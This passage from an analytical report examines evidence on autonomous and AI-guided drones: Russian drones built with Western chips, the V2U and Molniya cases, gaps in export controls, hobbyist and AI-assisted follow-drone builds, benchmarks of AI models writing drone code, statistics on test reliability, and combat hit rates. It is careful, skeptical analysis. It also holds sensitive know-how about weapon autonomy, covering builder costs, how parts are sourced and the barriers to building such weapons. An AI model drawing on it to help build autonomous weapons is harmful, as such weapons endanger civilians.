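Crews also need training, even when software does some of the flying. Bondar describes Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network that has trained thousands of soldiers, reservists and civilians. Its courses usually last two to three months and cover drone flying, tactics against enemy drones, and how to use new equipment in combat units. The Ukrainian estimate for learning to use a drone with autonomous features is 30 minutes to a day. The difference suggests that software removes only a small part of what a crew has to learn.

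Boards and open software have therefore helped lone builders more than armies, because armies could already hire people who knew how to put a neural network on a chip, and students usually could not.

### The 705 "AI-relevant" parts

Ukraine's military intelligence service takes apart Russian weapons that Ukrainian forces recover and lists the electronics it finds in an online database, War & Sanctions. In January 2026 the database held more than 5,350 components from missiles, drones and other weapons. From these, Bondar selected the 705 drone parts that sense, compute or store data, because a neural network on a drone needs all three. She sorted them by the country where each manufacturer has its headquarters.

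| Type of part | Number | Share from US firms | Approximate number from US firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% | 264 |
| Memory | 122 | 69% | 84 |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% | 45 |
| All | 705 | 56% | 393 |

The last column and the overall share follow from her percentages. Chinese firms made less than 9 percent of the 705 parts, which surprised many readers because news about Russian drones usually stresses China's role.

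The finding is useful, but the filters are very broad. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory run AI software, as she acknowledges, and many ordinary chips could. Switzerland supplied more than a fifth of the processors, probably because STMicroelectronics, a large maker of the small control chips used in motors and autopilots, has its headquarters in Geneva. Such a chip can run a tiny neural network, but in most drones it only keeps the aircraft level. The sensor category includes accelerometers and gyroscopes, which nearly every drone needs to fly. By these rules, a consumer camera drone would contain several AI-relevant parts.

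Some of the drones in Bondar's case studies contain commercial parts but have little autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who examined the Orion, a large Russian surveillance and strike drone, found many commercial American components but not the kind of computer that onboard AI typically requires. Bondar describes it as a conventionally piloted aircraft with a little automatic assistance. The specialists also found a Jetson module in a reconnaissance drone from the Russian firm ZALA, but Bondar concludes that people on the ground choose the targets in ZALA's system and the attack drone mostly carries out their decision.

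She names only three recovered drones with NVIDIA computers: the ZALA aircraft, a Shahed-136 and the V2U, a newer attack drone. The database may contain more, and other makers' chips can run the same kind of software. Still, drones with a dedicated AI computer probably account for only a small part of the 465 processors, so the "57 percent of AI processors" figure is not a measure of autonomous weapons.

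Sorting parts by company headquarters does not show where they were made or who sold them to Russia. The count also left out motors, batteries and airframes. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, the V2U has an American AI module but a Chinese motor and Chinese batteries. The carrier board under the module is also Chinese. Counting every part in a drone, or weighting the parts by cost, might produce a quite different ranking of countries.

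The sample is also not random. It depends on which drones came down in one piece, which ones the specialists had time to examine, and which findings they chose to publish. A drone that works as intended destroys its own electronics, so failures may make up too much of the database. The database also leaves out parts that Russia tried to buy and did not get. A single count from January 2026 can't show whether Russia was getting more AI hardware or less.

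Bondar writes that the parts do not confirm autonomy, and that their effect on the battlefield "cannot be fully determined from open-source evidence". The 705 parts do show that Russian drone makers were still using Western civilian electronics on a large scale almost four years after the full-scale invasion and the sanctions that followed. This is evidence of a large state's access to parts under sanctions, but it doesn't show how far autonomy has spread.

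The same caution applies to newer finds. On 12 August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) reported a Jetson module in the S-71 Monochrome, a new Russian cruise missile, which it said "may indicate" the use of AI. The agency used the find to argue for tighter sanctions, so it had a reason to publicise it, but here it claimed no more than the part could support.

### The V2U and its operator link

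A missing radio makes a stronger case for autonomy, because without one nobody can steer the drone or approve its target after launch. Bondar used this reasoning when she wrote that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system", the V2U. The published record of the V2U is more complicated than that phrase suggests.

| Date | Event | Operator link |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The drone appears at a public display in Kazan, Russia | Not known |
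| February 2025 | First known use in combat, in Ukraine's Sumy region | Probably present |
| May 2025 | Seven drones attack the village of Velykyi Burluk | Probably present |
| June and July 2025 | Ukrainian forces recover more examples | Present (mobile-phone modem) |
| September 2025 | At least three examples reported | Absent |
| October and November 2025 | Further examples, which Bondar cites | Absent |
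| February 2026 | A report of a V2U with a new Chinese modem | Present in that example |

The attack on Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 is the best-known evidence of the V2U's abilities. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects recovered drones, said that seven of them detected a cluster of vehicles and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. Bondar presents this as group decision-making by the drones. But in June Ukrainian intelligence said a person could fly the V2U by camera over the mobile-phone network, and the examples from June and July had modems. The drones used in May very probably had modems too, so a human operator could have seen the vehicles and given the order.

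Long War Journal was more careful, making its conclusions conditional on the drones having chosen by themselves. It also noted that the intelligence service had not addressed whether the drones could cooperate. The account comes from one outside expert. Bondar concedes that her explanation of how the drones kept together is an inference she can't confirm. The attack doesn't establish whether the V2U was autonomous in May 2025.

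The evidence from the autumn is better. In late September 2025, before the months that Bondar gives, Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reported that specialists had found at least three V2Us with no modem, so no one could have controlled them in flight. They therefore meet the half of the Pentagon's definition that concerns operating without human control, but it remains unclear whether they selected their own targets. An older cruise missile also flies without an operator, but it isn't considered autonomous in this sense because a person picks its destination beforehand.

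Ukrainian specialists who examined the V2U reported a trained recognition model on its computer, which is a good reason to think it looked for targets. How well it did so is uncertain. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike anything else near the front, so a drone could detect them fairly easily, but both armies also use civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to tell apart from other traffic. If the drones at Velykyi Burluk acted autonomously, the attack might be evidence of that weakness. Long War Journal mentions another possibility, that somebody had programmed the drones to target civilian vehicles.

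In February 2026 Beskrestnov reported a V2U with a Chinese modem for a mesh network, in which devices pass messages to one another, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems Into V2U Strike Drones* adds that Russia uses similar modems on several other drones. This fits poorly with Bondar's "clear transition toward fully autonomous operation", since a modem might carry messages between drones, pictures back to an operator, or orders. Russian engineers may have been testing versions with and without a link side by side, and removing the link may have been an experiment rather than the final step in the drone's development. Russia has probably used the V2U autonomously at times, in unknown numbers, but the drone also exists in versions with a link.

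The V2U appeared in public three months before NVIDIA halved the price of its entry-level kit, so the price cut did not prompt the project. Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 V2Us a day by mid-May 2025. At one board per drone and the 2026 list price, the boards would cost between $360,000 and $600,000 a month, a trivial sum for a state at war.

### Drones without a link in 2026

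In 2026 similar reports began to appear about the Molniya, which Russia already mass-produces. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* described one that had struck a Ukrainian facility and contained a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones around the city of Zaporizhzhia since May.

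On 6 July one of these drones killed three civilians near a petrol station there: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the attack in August, and *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the article, lists the evidence that Ukrainian experts and officials gave. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator. About six flew together, and none sent out radio signals. Investigators found an unencrypted Jetson Orin computer inside, so they could read the terrain pictures it held and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack.

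The software evidence makes this a better case than the V2U in May 2025, because it bears on both whether the machine selected its target and whether a person could intervene. But almost all of that evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the NVIDIA computers in two other drones from the same campaign, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. NVIDIA confirmed that the photographs showed its product, which supports the account of the hardware but not of the code. Outside specialists would need a copy of the software to check what it did.

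The drone missed its target. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The hit rate can't be estimated from one failure, but the crash shows that a force may use such a drone over a city before it can reliably fly around buildings, and that an autonomous weapon can kill people its software did not select.

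"Fully autonomous" may also be the wrong label for this drone under the American definitions. According to the Ukrainian account, a person sent it to a particular petrol station, and the software then chose what to strike there, probably a propane tank. If the drone could attack only within that station, a lawyer could argue that a human selected the target and the machine selected only the aim point, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. If it would have attacked any propane tank it found on the way, it was autonomous. The published evidence does not show which is true, and the difference matters to anyone counting autonomous weapons.

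Bondar told the New York Times that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. In April she had written that Russia was still using the V2U despite civilian casualties. The two statements are consistent if the earlier casualties were injuries, or deaths that she did not consider well enough documented.

The day after the New York Times article appeared, the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* concluded that Russia had begun "limited deployment" of fully autonomous fixed-wing attack drones. That seems about right, although the institute relied on the same article and did not examine any wreckage. Nobody has published how many of the Molniyas that Russia launches lack a link. Meduza notes that until now both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal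 guidance. Ukraine is also testing target-selecting drones in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

Other claims have less evidence behind them. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reported a 2025 LinkedIn post in which a Ukrainian major general said that a Shahed variant with a Jetson computer could identify targets by itself. The CSIS study confirms that Ukraine recovered a Jetson from a Shahed. But the targeting claim comes from the general, whose post also complained about how slowly Ukraine buys new weapons, and a computer of this kind can equally be used for navigation.

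### Export controls on small computers

Western governments restrict exports of advanced electronics to Russia and widened those restrictions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Jetson boards have still reached Russian weapons. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), NVIDIA told the New York Times that it does not sell the boards in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it can't track each device after the first sale. The module in the S-71 missile was dated March 2025, so it can't have come from stock made before the invasion.

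The company's account of the difficulty is self-interested but plausible. A control works best on a product with few buyers and few uses. More than three million developers use NVIDIA's robotics tools, and large distributors and Amazon sell the entry-level kit to anyone. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, uses the same kit on its aircraft. A computer that can recognise a back garden from the air can also be used to recognise targets, so a manufacturer can't easily design a version that works for parcel delivery but not for weapons.

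Resale weakens even a strict seller's controls. The customer checks that Russell proposes could work for large orders of finished drones, but for a board that costs a few hundred dollars, they would cover only the first buyer. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites the case as an example of how hard it is to deny technology to an adversary.

Buyers can also switch products. Robotics developers who complained about the 2026 prices were comparing computers from AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and others, and terminal guidance that only follows a locked-on object needs far less computing power than any of these provide. Bondar thinks Molniya's designers chose ordinary civilian electronics partly because governments find them hard to restrict. Less demanding software can run on a wider range of chips, so any one restriction achieves less. Builders of drones that must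 identify their own targets have fewer chips to choose from, so controls probably do more to limit that kind of autonomy than to limit terminal guidance.

The controls may still be limiting Russia's drone production. Ukraine's intelligence service argues, from two years of examining wreckage, that Russia still can't fully replace foreign high-tech parts with its own. If so, Russia depends on goods that it has to get indirectly, probably at higher prices and with less certainty about quantity. Recovered parts don't show how many drones Russia couldn't build for lack of a computer. The number of Western chips in the database is therefore consistent both with controls that barely work and with controls that have kept production well below what Russia wanted. Evidence on what Russian buyers pay, or on production that stalled for lack of chips, would help distinguish between these possibilities.

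The 2026 price rise added $150 to the entry-level kit, which is half the reported cost of the simplest Molniya but only 3 percent of the cost of the $5,000 version. As a rough guide, a control that raised prices by a similar amount might keep target-recognising computers off the cheapest mass-produced drones while having almost no effect on expensive drones or small experimental batches.

Export controls based on destination country also don't cover some of the builders Russell and Scharre argued about. A hobbyist or lone attacker who lives where the boards are sold openly can buy one from a shop without any export taking place. How much the controls affect armed groups depends on where they can buy boards and how many they need.

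## Hobbyist demonstrations and controlled experiments

Several people have tried to make a drone that follows a person, using cheap hardware and free software. Two engineers had one working within hours, while a reporter spent months on his and ended up with a wrecked drone. Researchers have also run experiments in which they set the task beforehand and counted the failures, which hobbyists rarely do. These experiments are better evidence of the technology's reliability, although most took place indoors and only one included an attempt to mislead the drone.

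### Drones that follow a person

Luis Wenus, an entrepreneur and engineer, announced the best-known demonstration on X on 2 March 2024. He had first made a small drone chase people "as a game". He and Robert Lukoszko then made it fly toward them at full speed, and added face recognition that worked at up to 10 metres, according to Live Science. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers that distance in one second, so this one could probably chase a person from much further away than it could identify them.

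They needed only a few hours partly because they started with a commercial drone, and its manufacturer had already done the hard work of making it fly. Wenus said he would not publish the code, which was responsible but means outsiders can't repeat the test. Live Science gave no price, number of flights or count of failures. Wenus was also arguing that public places need defences against drones, so he had a reason to stress how easy the project was. His video is good evidence that two skilled people could do this at least once in early 2024.

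He expected AI to make such software easier to write, and it has. In 2026 NBC News reported on a consumer drone costing about $100 that used face recognition to follow a person around a house, flying through doorways and around lamps. People built its programs with publicly available AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, according to OODA Loop's brief summary of the story, *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*.

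The evaluation NBC covered was very probably Drone-Bench, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, though Anthropic's *Project Pilot* places the flights in an office, not a house. Andon divided the job of finding and following a particular person into five tasks: mapping the office, working out the drone's position, flying between rooms, recognising the person and following them. AI experts who were not full-time roboticists wrote a solution to each task with the help of coding assistants. Their combined solutions flew the drone successfully from start to finish.

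Andon then tested whether 15 AI models could match those solutions with no human help, mostly in simulation. In ten runs at each task, the models matched the human-and-AI solution at least once on four of the five tasks. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it on average on only three. The best score on mapping was about 47 percent of the reference. On the real drone, Fable 5's code followed a person more closely than the reference code did, but it flew the drone into a wall that it had classified as a doorway.

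The smooth flight through doorways that NBC described therefore probably came from people and AI working together. AI assistants wrote much of the code, so "AI wrote the code" would be a fair headline, but people had divided up the problem and put the pieces together.

Anthropic found that the models' average runs were about six months behind their best runs, so it takes roughly that long for something models can do once to become something they usually do. At that pace, the mapping score from mid-2026 may already be out of date.

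Anthropic acknowledges that Drone-Bench's conditions were narrow. The drone flew slowly, in one office, with few people around. Other researchers have worked outdoors. The Russian news article *Бежать теперь бесполезно* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October on drones that can chase a person through dense forest without GPS or an operator.

The AI models in Drone-Bench wrote programs beforehand and did not steer the drone. Andon said in the discussion under its announcement, *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, that letting models choose each movement made the drone too slow to follow anyone, and that the models were "really bad at this". This is some evidence against the prediction that large language models will soon direct drones in flight, at least for short chases.

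### A reporter's failed attempt

In *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), Matt Smith, a freelance reporter with little technical background, describes trying to build a drone that would find and follow a target by itself. With AI assistance, he had software within a day that could recognise and track a moving object, but the aircraft took months. He waited a month for a kit that never arrived, then hired a local helper who knew electronics and remote-control vehicles, and took advice from drone specialists in Africa and South Asia.

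After several crashes, the drone flew a preset route by itself in late July 2026. It then returned to within a few feet of its launch point and hit the ground at high speed. The tracking software was apparently never tested in flight.

Smith set out to show that almost anyone could build such a machine, so his report of failure is more credible than a report of success would have been. The Future of Life Institute, the group behind *Slaughterbots*, supported the Bulletin's coverage, which also adds credibility to a result that plays down the danger. This was only one attempt by one person, but failures like his are probably much more common than the published record suggests, because people whose drones crash seldom write articles about it.

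Wenus and Lukoszko probably needed only a few hours, compared with Smith's several months, because they were engineers and had an aircraft that already flew. Smith had neither advantage, and AI assistance made up for his inexperience with code far better than for his inexperience with wiring. Other evidence also suggests that writing the software is now the easy part. In *Robot builds a robot's brain*, Burke (2025) had an AI model write every line of a program for planning and commanding drone flights, and used it to fly a real drone.

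### Project Fetch

A controlled experiment can separate the effect of AI help from that of the builder's own skill. Anthropic ran one in August 2025 using robot dogs. It is relevant to drones because the participants had to control an unfamiliar machine with their own software, as a drone builder does.

For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly divided eight employees with little experience of robots into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude, its AI model. Each team had one day to connect computers to a robot, read its sensors, write a program to steer it, and get it to find and fetch a beach ball by itself. Anthropic reported that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. Neither team's robot fetched the ball unaided.

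*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026), a follow-up with the same title as the original, reported three trials in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands.

| | Team without Claude (2025) | Team with Claude (2025) | Claude alone (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | under 10 minutes |
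| Time for a set of five tasks | did not finish all five | 264 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| Robot fetched the ball by itself | No | No | No |

The 2025 comparison is weak evidence about the size of the benefit because there were only two teams. If Claude had made no difference, the team that had it would still have been faster half the time, because it happened to have better programmers. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so the team without it had lost a familiar tool. Anthropic thinks the gap would probably be smaller among people less used to AI.

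Luck is much less likely to explain the 2026 result, because Claude alone was about 19 times as fast as the faster human team and its times varied little between trials. It was also at least ten times as fast on every task that a human team had finished. In ten months, the AI went from helping people program to replacing most of their programming.

In 2025 Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. The team without Claude still had not connected by lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. Tedious problems like this used to stop beginners. Smith had similar difficulties, but he had to fix them by hand, and a chatbot can't see a misplaced wire.

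The robots also made mistakes that would matter more on an aircraft. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab it. The same team trained its software to recognise green balls, but it failed when the ball was on green artificial grass. In 2026 Claude still could not nudge the ball back to the start with enough control, although a researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch it.

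### How many flights prove reliability

The rule that 29 straight successes show 90 percent reliability assumes that a drone has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every flight and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in *n* flights is then *pⁿ*. Solving *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*), the lowest reliability that would still give a 5 percent chance of *n* straight successes. Statisticians call this the 95 percent lower bound on reliability.

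| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% lower bound on reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Ilie and colleagues describe Claude as "quite reliable" at the robot tasks within its abilities. That may well be right, but three successes in three trials only establish, at 95 percent confidence, that it succeeds more than 37 percent of the time. With ten runs per task, Drone-Bench could have established a lower bound of at most 74 percent. The true success rate can be far above the lower bound, and even a drone that has flown successfully only once might be almost perfect.

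A single failure raises the number of flights needed to show 90 percent reliability from 29 to 46.

The calculation works only if the tester counts every flight. A drone that succeeds one time in twenty has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and one success is enough for a video. If a hundred people each flew such a drone once, about five of them would have a video of a successful flight. Even a steady stream of these videos therefore doesn't show that the typical attempt succeeds. Estimating the success rate would require knowing how many people tried.

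A long chain of steps also reduces reliability. If a flight has six steps between take-off and arrival, each succeeds 90 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, the whole flight succeeds 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). For the whole flight to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 98.3 percent of the time. A tester would need 171 straight successes on every step to show that. Testing complete flights takes less testing, but a failed flight may not reveal which step was responsible.

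Real failures are not fully independent. Bad light, for example, might spoil several steps at once. The flight would succeed 90 percent of the time if all six steps always failed together, but only 40 percent of the time if no two ever failed on the same flight. Failures can also spread from one step to the next. In Drone-Bench, Fable 5 did four of the five tasks well, but errors in its map produced errors in the drone's estimated position, and the drone hit a wall instead of reaching the next room.

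### Racing against human champions

Drone racing has produced some of the best public data on fast autonomous flight, because organisers set the course and record the times. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) introduced Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human world champions. Swift won several races on an indoor track against each of three champions flying FPV drones. Its developers trained it using external motion-tracking cameras, which made the result harder to reproduce elsewhere.

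A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed some of that help. The organisers supplied the drones and allowed only onboard sensors, with no external tracking and no precise measurement of the track. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe in *MonoRace* how their team from Delft University of Technology won. The drone had one camera and a computer from NVIDIA's Jetson family, and had to fly two laps through 11 square gates in a hall 100 metres long. Delft's fastest time was 16.56 seconds, with a top speed of about 100 kilometres an hour.

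DeGeurin (2026), in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, calls the Delft drone's win the first time an AI-controlled drone beat a human pilot in an international competition. He dates the race to November 2025, but Bahnam and colleagues give 11 and 12 April. The drone knocked out three world champions, none of whom recorded a finishing time against it. The drone recorded no time in the final either, so it seems to have won that heat without completing the course. It was still clearly faster, with times of 17.2 and 16.6 seconds, while the two humans who got furthest took between 19.7 and 24.1 seconds in the heats they finished.

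The team's flight counts are a better measure of reliability than its victory. Bahnam and colleagues trained several versions of the software, and the faster ones crashed more often. The most reliable version succeeded on 38 of 43 flights (88.4 percent), which gives a 95 percent lower confidence bound of about 77 percent on its success rate. The version that won the solo time trial succeeded on five of seven flights, for a lower bound of only 34 percent. Both crashes happened because hard manoeuvres overloaded a motion sensor. After the team corrected for this, the drone succeeded on all three flights, which the team reports as 100 percent. That is encouraging, but three flights are too few to show that the correction worked.

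Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the failures of the reliable version to development problems or hardware. That distinction helps in judging the software, but a user would lose the drone either way. In ten recorded flights, interference from a badly placed camera cable spoiled between 8 and 75 percent of the images, and two of those flights ended in crashes. The organisers had designed the drone, so even the best software team in the competition had to deal with a hardware fault it had not caused.

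In a January 2026 rematch, Minchan Kim, a South Korean champion, beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute by five races to four, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. In the deciding race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that her drone, unlike human pilots, can't recover after a mishap. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, only one finished. Two clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course.

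The institute's drone was nevertheless the fastest autonomous entry, as Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight* confirms. Al Shehhi said her team was about two and a half years old and was racing against teams with more than a decade in the field. This is slight evidence against Andrea and Mauro Gilli's view that experience accumulates slowly and is hard to catch up with. But the institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government, so its success is little evidence of what builders without money can do.

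Interest in autonomous drone racing has grown quickly. A Czech team reached the top ten of a 2026 contest with thousands of entrants, according to Brejlová in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. Every team used the same drone, which had a single camera and no satellite navigation. Many entrants presumably never flew a real drone, but the size of the contest suggests that the software skills are no longer rare.

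### Flights in unfamiliar conditions

All the bounds above assume that the test flights resemble flights in combat. DeGeurin describes the Abu Dhabi track as "non-controlled", which is fair compared with a laboratory, but it was indoors, with no wind or rain, and the drone knew the layout in advance. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their software depends heavily on the gates being rectangular. The American defence company Anduril also holds the races of its 2026 contest, the AI Grand Prix, indoors and promises "consistent lighting for fairness", which removes one of the main reasons that drones fail. Al Shehhi named unfamiliar lighting and turbulence from nearby drones as her own drone's weaknesses.

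Autonomous flight software can fail when it is moved to a different drone. A University of Illinois team moved its software to the competition organisers' drone, which was built to the same specifications as its own, according to the Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Illinois team looks forward to future after Abu Dhabi Autonomous Drone competition*. The drone flew properly under manual control, but the delays in its sensor readings varied too much, and it crashed in a test of autonomous flight.

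Simulation has the same problem. Bahnam and colleagues ran each version of their software through 100 simulated flights, and each succeeded about 90 percent of the time. The simulator predicted race times well but crashes poorly, because it did not reproduce the errors that the camera software made on real flights, so a few dozen real flights would have been better evidence of reliability than the 100 simulated ones.

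Computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, printed a pattern on an umbrella and opened it in front of camera drones that were following a person. The tracking software wrongly detected the person moving away, so the drone flew closer to keep its usual distance, until the researchers could catch it with a net or make it crash. The method worked on three commercial models, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, according to UC Irvine (2026), and the team informed both manufacturers.

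UC Irvine's announcement doesn't include how often the trick failed. The result also doesn't transfer directly to weapons, because the umbrella exploits the way these drones keep their distance from a target, which a one-way attack drone doesn't do. The general lesson, that routine success can hide a weakness, is more worrying for a builder. These popular drones follow people successfully every day, but no number of ordinary flights would have revealed the problem, because nobody being followed was carrying the umbrella.

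The effect on reliability can be large. Suppose a drone succeeds 99 percent of the time in conditions like those of its tests and 50 percent of the time elsewhere. If a third of its real flights take place in other conditions, it will succeed about 83 percent of the time. But an enemy who discovers which conditions cause trouble will create them as often as possible, and the success rate will fall toward 50 percent. The 99 percent figure would be wrong in the field even though all 299 successes in testing were genuine. Combat results are therefore better evidence, although they are much messier.

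### Which barriers have fallen

Of the six barriers to a fielded weapon, the skill required has fallen furthest, mostly in software. An inexperienced reporter, AI experts without a robotics background and an AI model working alone all quickly produced usable control or tracking code. The skill required for the aircraft itself has fallen less. Someone who can buy a drone that already flies now needs little expertise for a demonstration, but a complete beginner who has to build the aircraft still faces a substantial obstacle. The skill barrier for a lone person is therefore low only for those with some engineering experience.

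Money and parts have also become minor barriers to a single demonstration, as the $100 drone shows. Small buyers can still have trouble getting parts. Smith's kit never arrived, and the Illinois team struggled with tariffs and delays in getting its components. These problems seem to delay a project by weeks rather than end it.

The demonstrations show that existing software can recognise common targets such as people and faces. None required a drone to tell a soldier from a civilian or find a camouflaged vehicle, so they are no evidence that free models can do either.

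The demonstrations provide almost no evidence about organisation or production, because the builders flew their own drones, usually one at a time, and repaired them between flights.

Testing will probably remain expensive even if the software becomes free. The simplest Russian Molniya fitted with the cheapest current Jetson kit would cost roughly $700. If every test destroyed one, showing 90 percent reliability would take 29 drones and about $20,000, and showing 99 percent would take 299 drones and about $209,000. Builders can avoid much of that cost by testing without crashing the drone, but they still have to fly the tests. At ten minutes each, 299 flights take about 50 hours, not counting repairs. A substantial change to the software means starting the count again, even if an AI model can rewrite the code in minutes.

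## How AI-guided drones have performed in combat

Unlike demonstrations, the war in Ukraine has involved thousands of flights by ordinary crews against an enemy trying to stop them. But the two armies publish few of their records, so most of the well-known numbers about AI-guided drones come from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers.

CSIS published the most cited hit rates for AI-guided drones in March 2025, in its study of Ukraine. Pilots flying by hand hit their targets about 10 to 20 percent of the time, while drones with autonomous navigation did so about 70 to 80 percent of the time. As a result, a unit could often use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. "Autonomous navigation" here mostly means terminal guidance.

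Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the study, got these figures from interviews, and people in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. She had little reason to exaggerate. She used to work in Ukraine's defence ministry, and she told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that her military contacts thought press accounts of robot warfare went far beyond what they saw. But readers can't tell whether the people who agreed with the figures had counted flights or heard the figures from somebody else.

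The figures also don't quite fit together. CSIS describes the gain in hit rate as three to four times, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is a gain of 3.5 to 8 times, or 5 at the midpoints. "Three to four times" works only if pilots were already hitting about 20 percent of their targets, and the drones-per-target figures suggest they were hitting fewer. A unit that uses eight or nine drones per hit has a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent, and going from there to 75 percent is a gain of six or seven times.

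### Two accounts of the ordinary pilot

How much AI guidance helps depends as much on the pilot as on the software. Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, from autumn 2024, cites a Ukrainian official who said that July that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30 and 50 percent, mainly because of jamming, and could be as low as 10 percent for new pilots. Operators who spoke to CSIS gave lower figures, saying that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time and only highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent.

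If the official was right about the ordinary unit, guidance that hits 75 percent of the time hits 1.5 to 2.5 times as often, which is useful but well short of five times. Both accounts could have been accurate when they were given, since jamming may have worsened in the months between them. They could also be the same rough estimates, passed from person to person and remembered differently.

The figure for guided drones has a similar history. The same official predicted in July 2024, eight months before CSIS published, that AI-operated FPV drones could reach a hit rate of about 80 percent. In October 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module for FPV drones, cited preliminary results from one brigade in which the module had raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported this as his claim. DroneXL's *Ukraine's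 AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, a trade-press rewrite of the story, presented it as "preliminary data" and said the modules had demonstrated remarkable results. CSIS had also interviewed Azhnyuk.

| Who gave the figure | Flown by hand | With guidance | Basis for the guided figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official, to Reuters, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | A prediction |
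| Soldiers and makers, to CSIS, published March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Agreement among interviewees |
| Azhnyuk, to Kyiv Independent, October 2025 | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade, supplied by the maker |

All three figures are near 80 percent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one is only a prediction and the other two rely on at least one informant in common. The true figure may still be about 80 percent.

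### What a wartime hit rate leaves out

A hit rate should be the share of launched drones that strike their intended target. Many drones fail before the guidance starts working, because they crash, lose their signal or never find a target. If the 75 percent counts only drones that got close enough for a pilot to lock on to a target, and 53 percent of launches get that far, then the hit rate per launch is about 40 percent (0.53 × 0.75).

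The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years. In May 2025 he called the technology "raw" and said it worked only passably on the small drones used along the front. Crews had trouble even getting quadcopters within range of a target. He thought terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances. As a manufacturer, he had a commercial reason to give a more favorable account.

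Crews also can't always see whether a strike succeeded. Dmytro Vovchuk, chief operating officer of the Ukrainian targeting-software company NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters in 2024 that heavy jamming around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation. His company had delivered more than 10,000 units by then. He said they had definitely destroyed three tanks and had hit many supply targets and some field headquarters. The number of confirmed strikes is a minimum and a poor guide to the hit rate, partly because many of the units may still have been in storage.

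The jamming that makes AI guidance useful also makes its hit rate hard to measure, because crews can lose the video feed before they see the result. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones, sees 40 hit and 20 miss, and loses the video on the other 40. The true hit rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. If the crew counts only the flights whose outcome it saw, it will report 67 percent, which could be off by more than 25 points even if it reports honestly.

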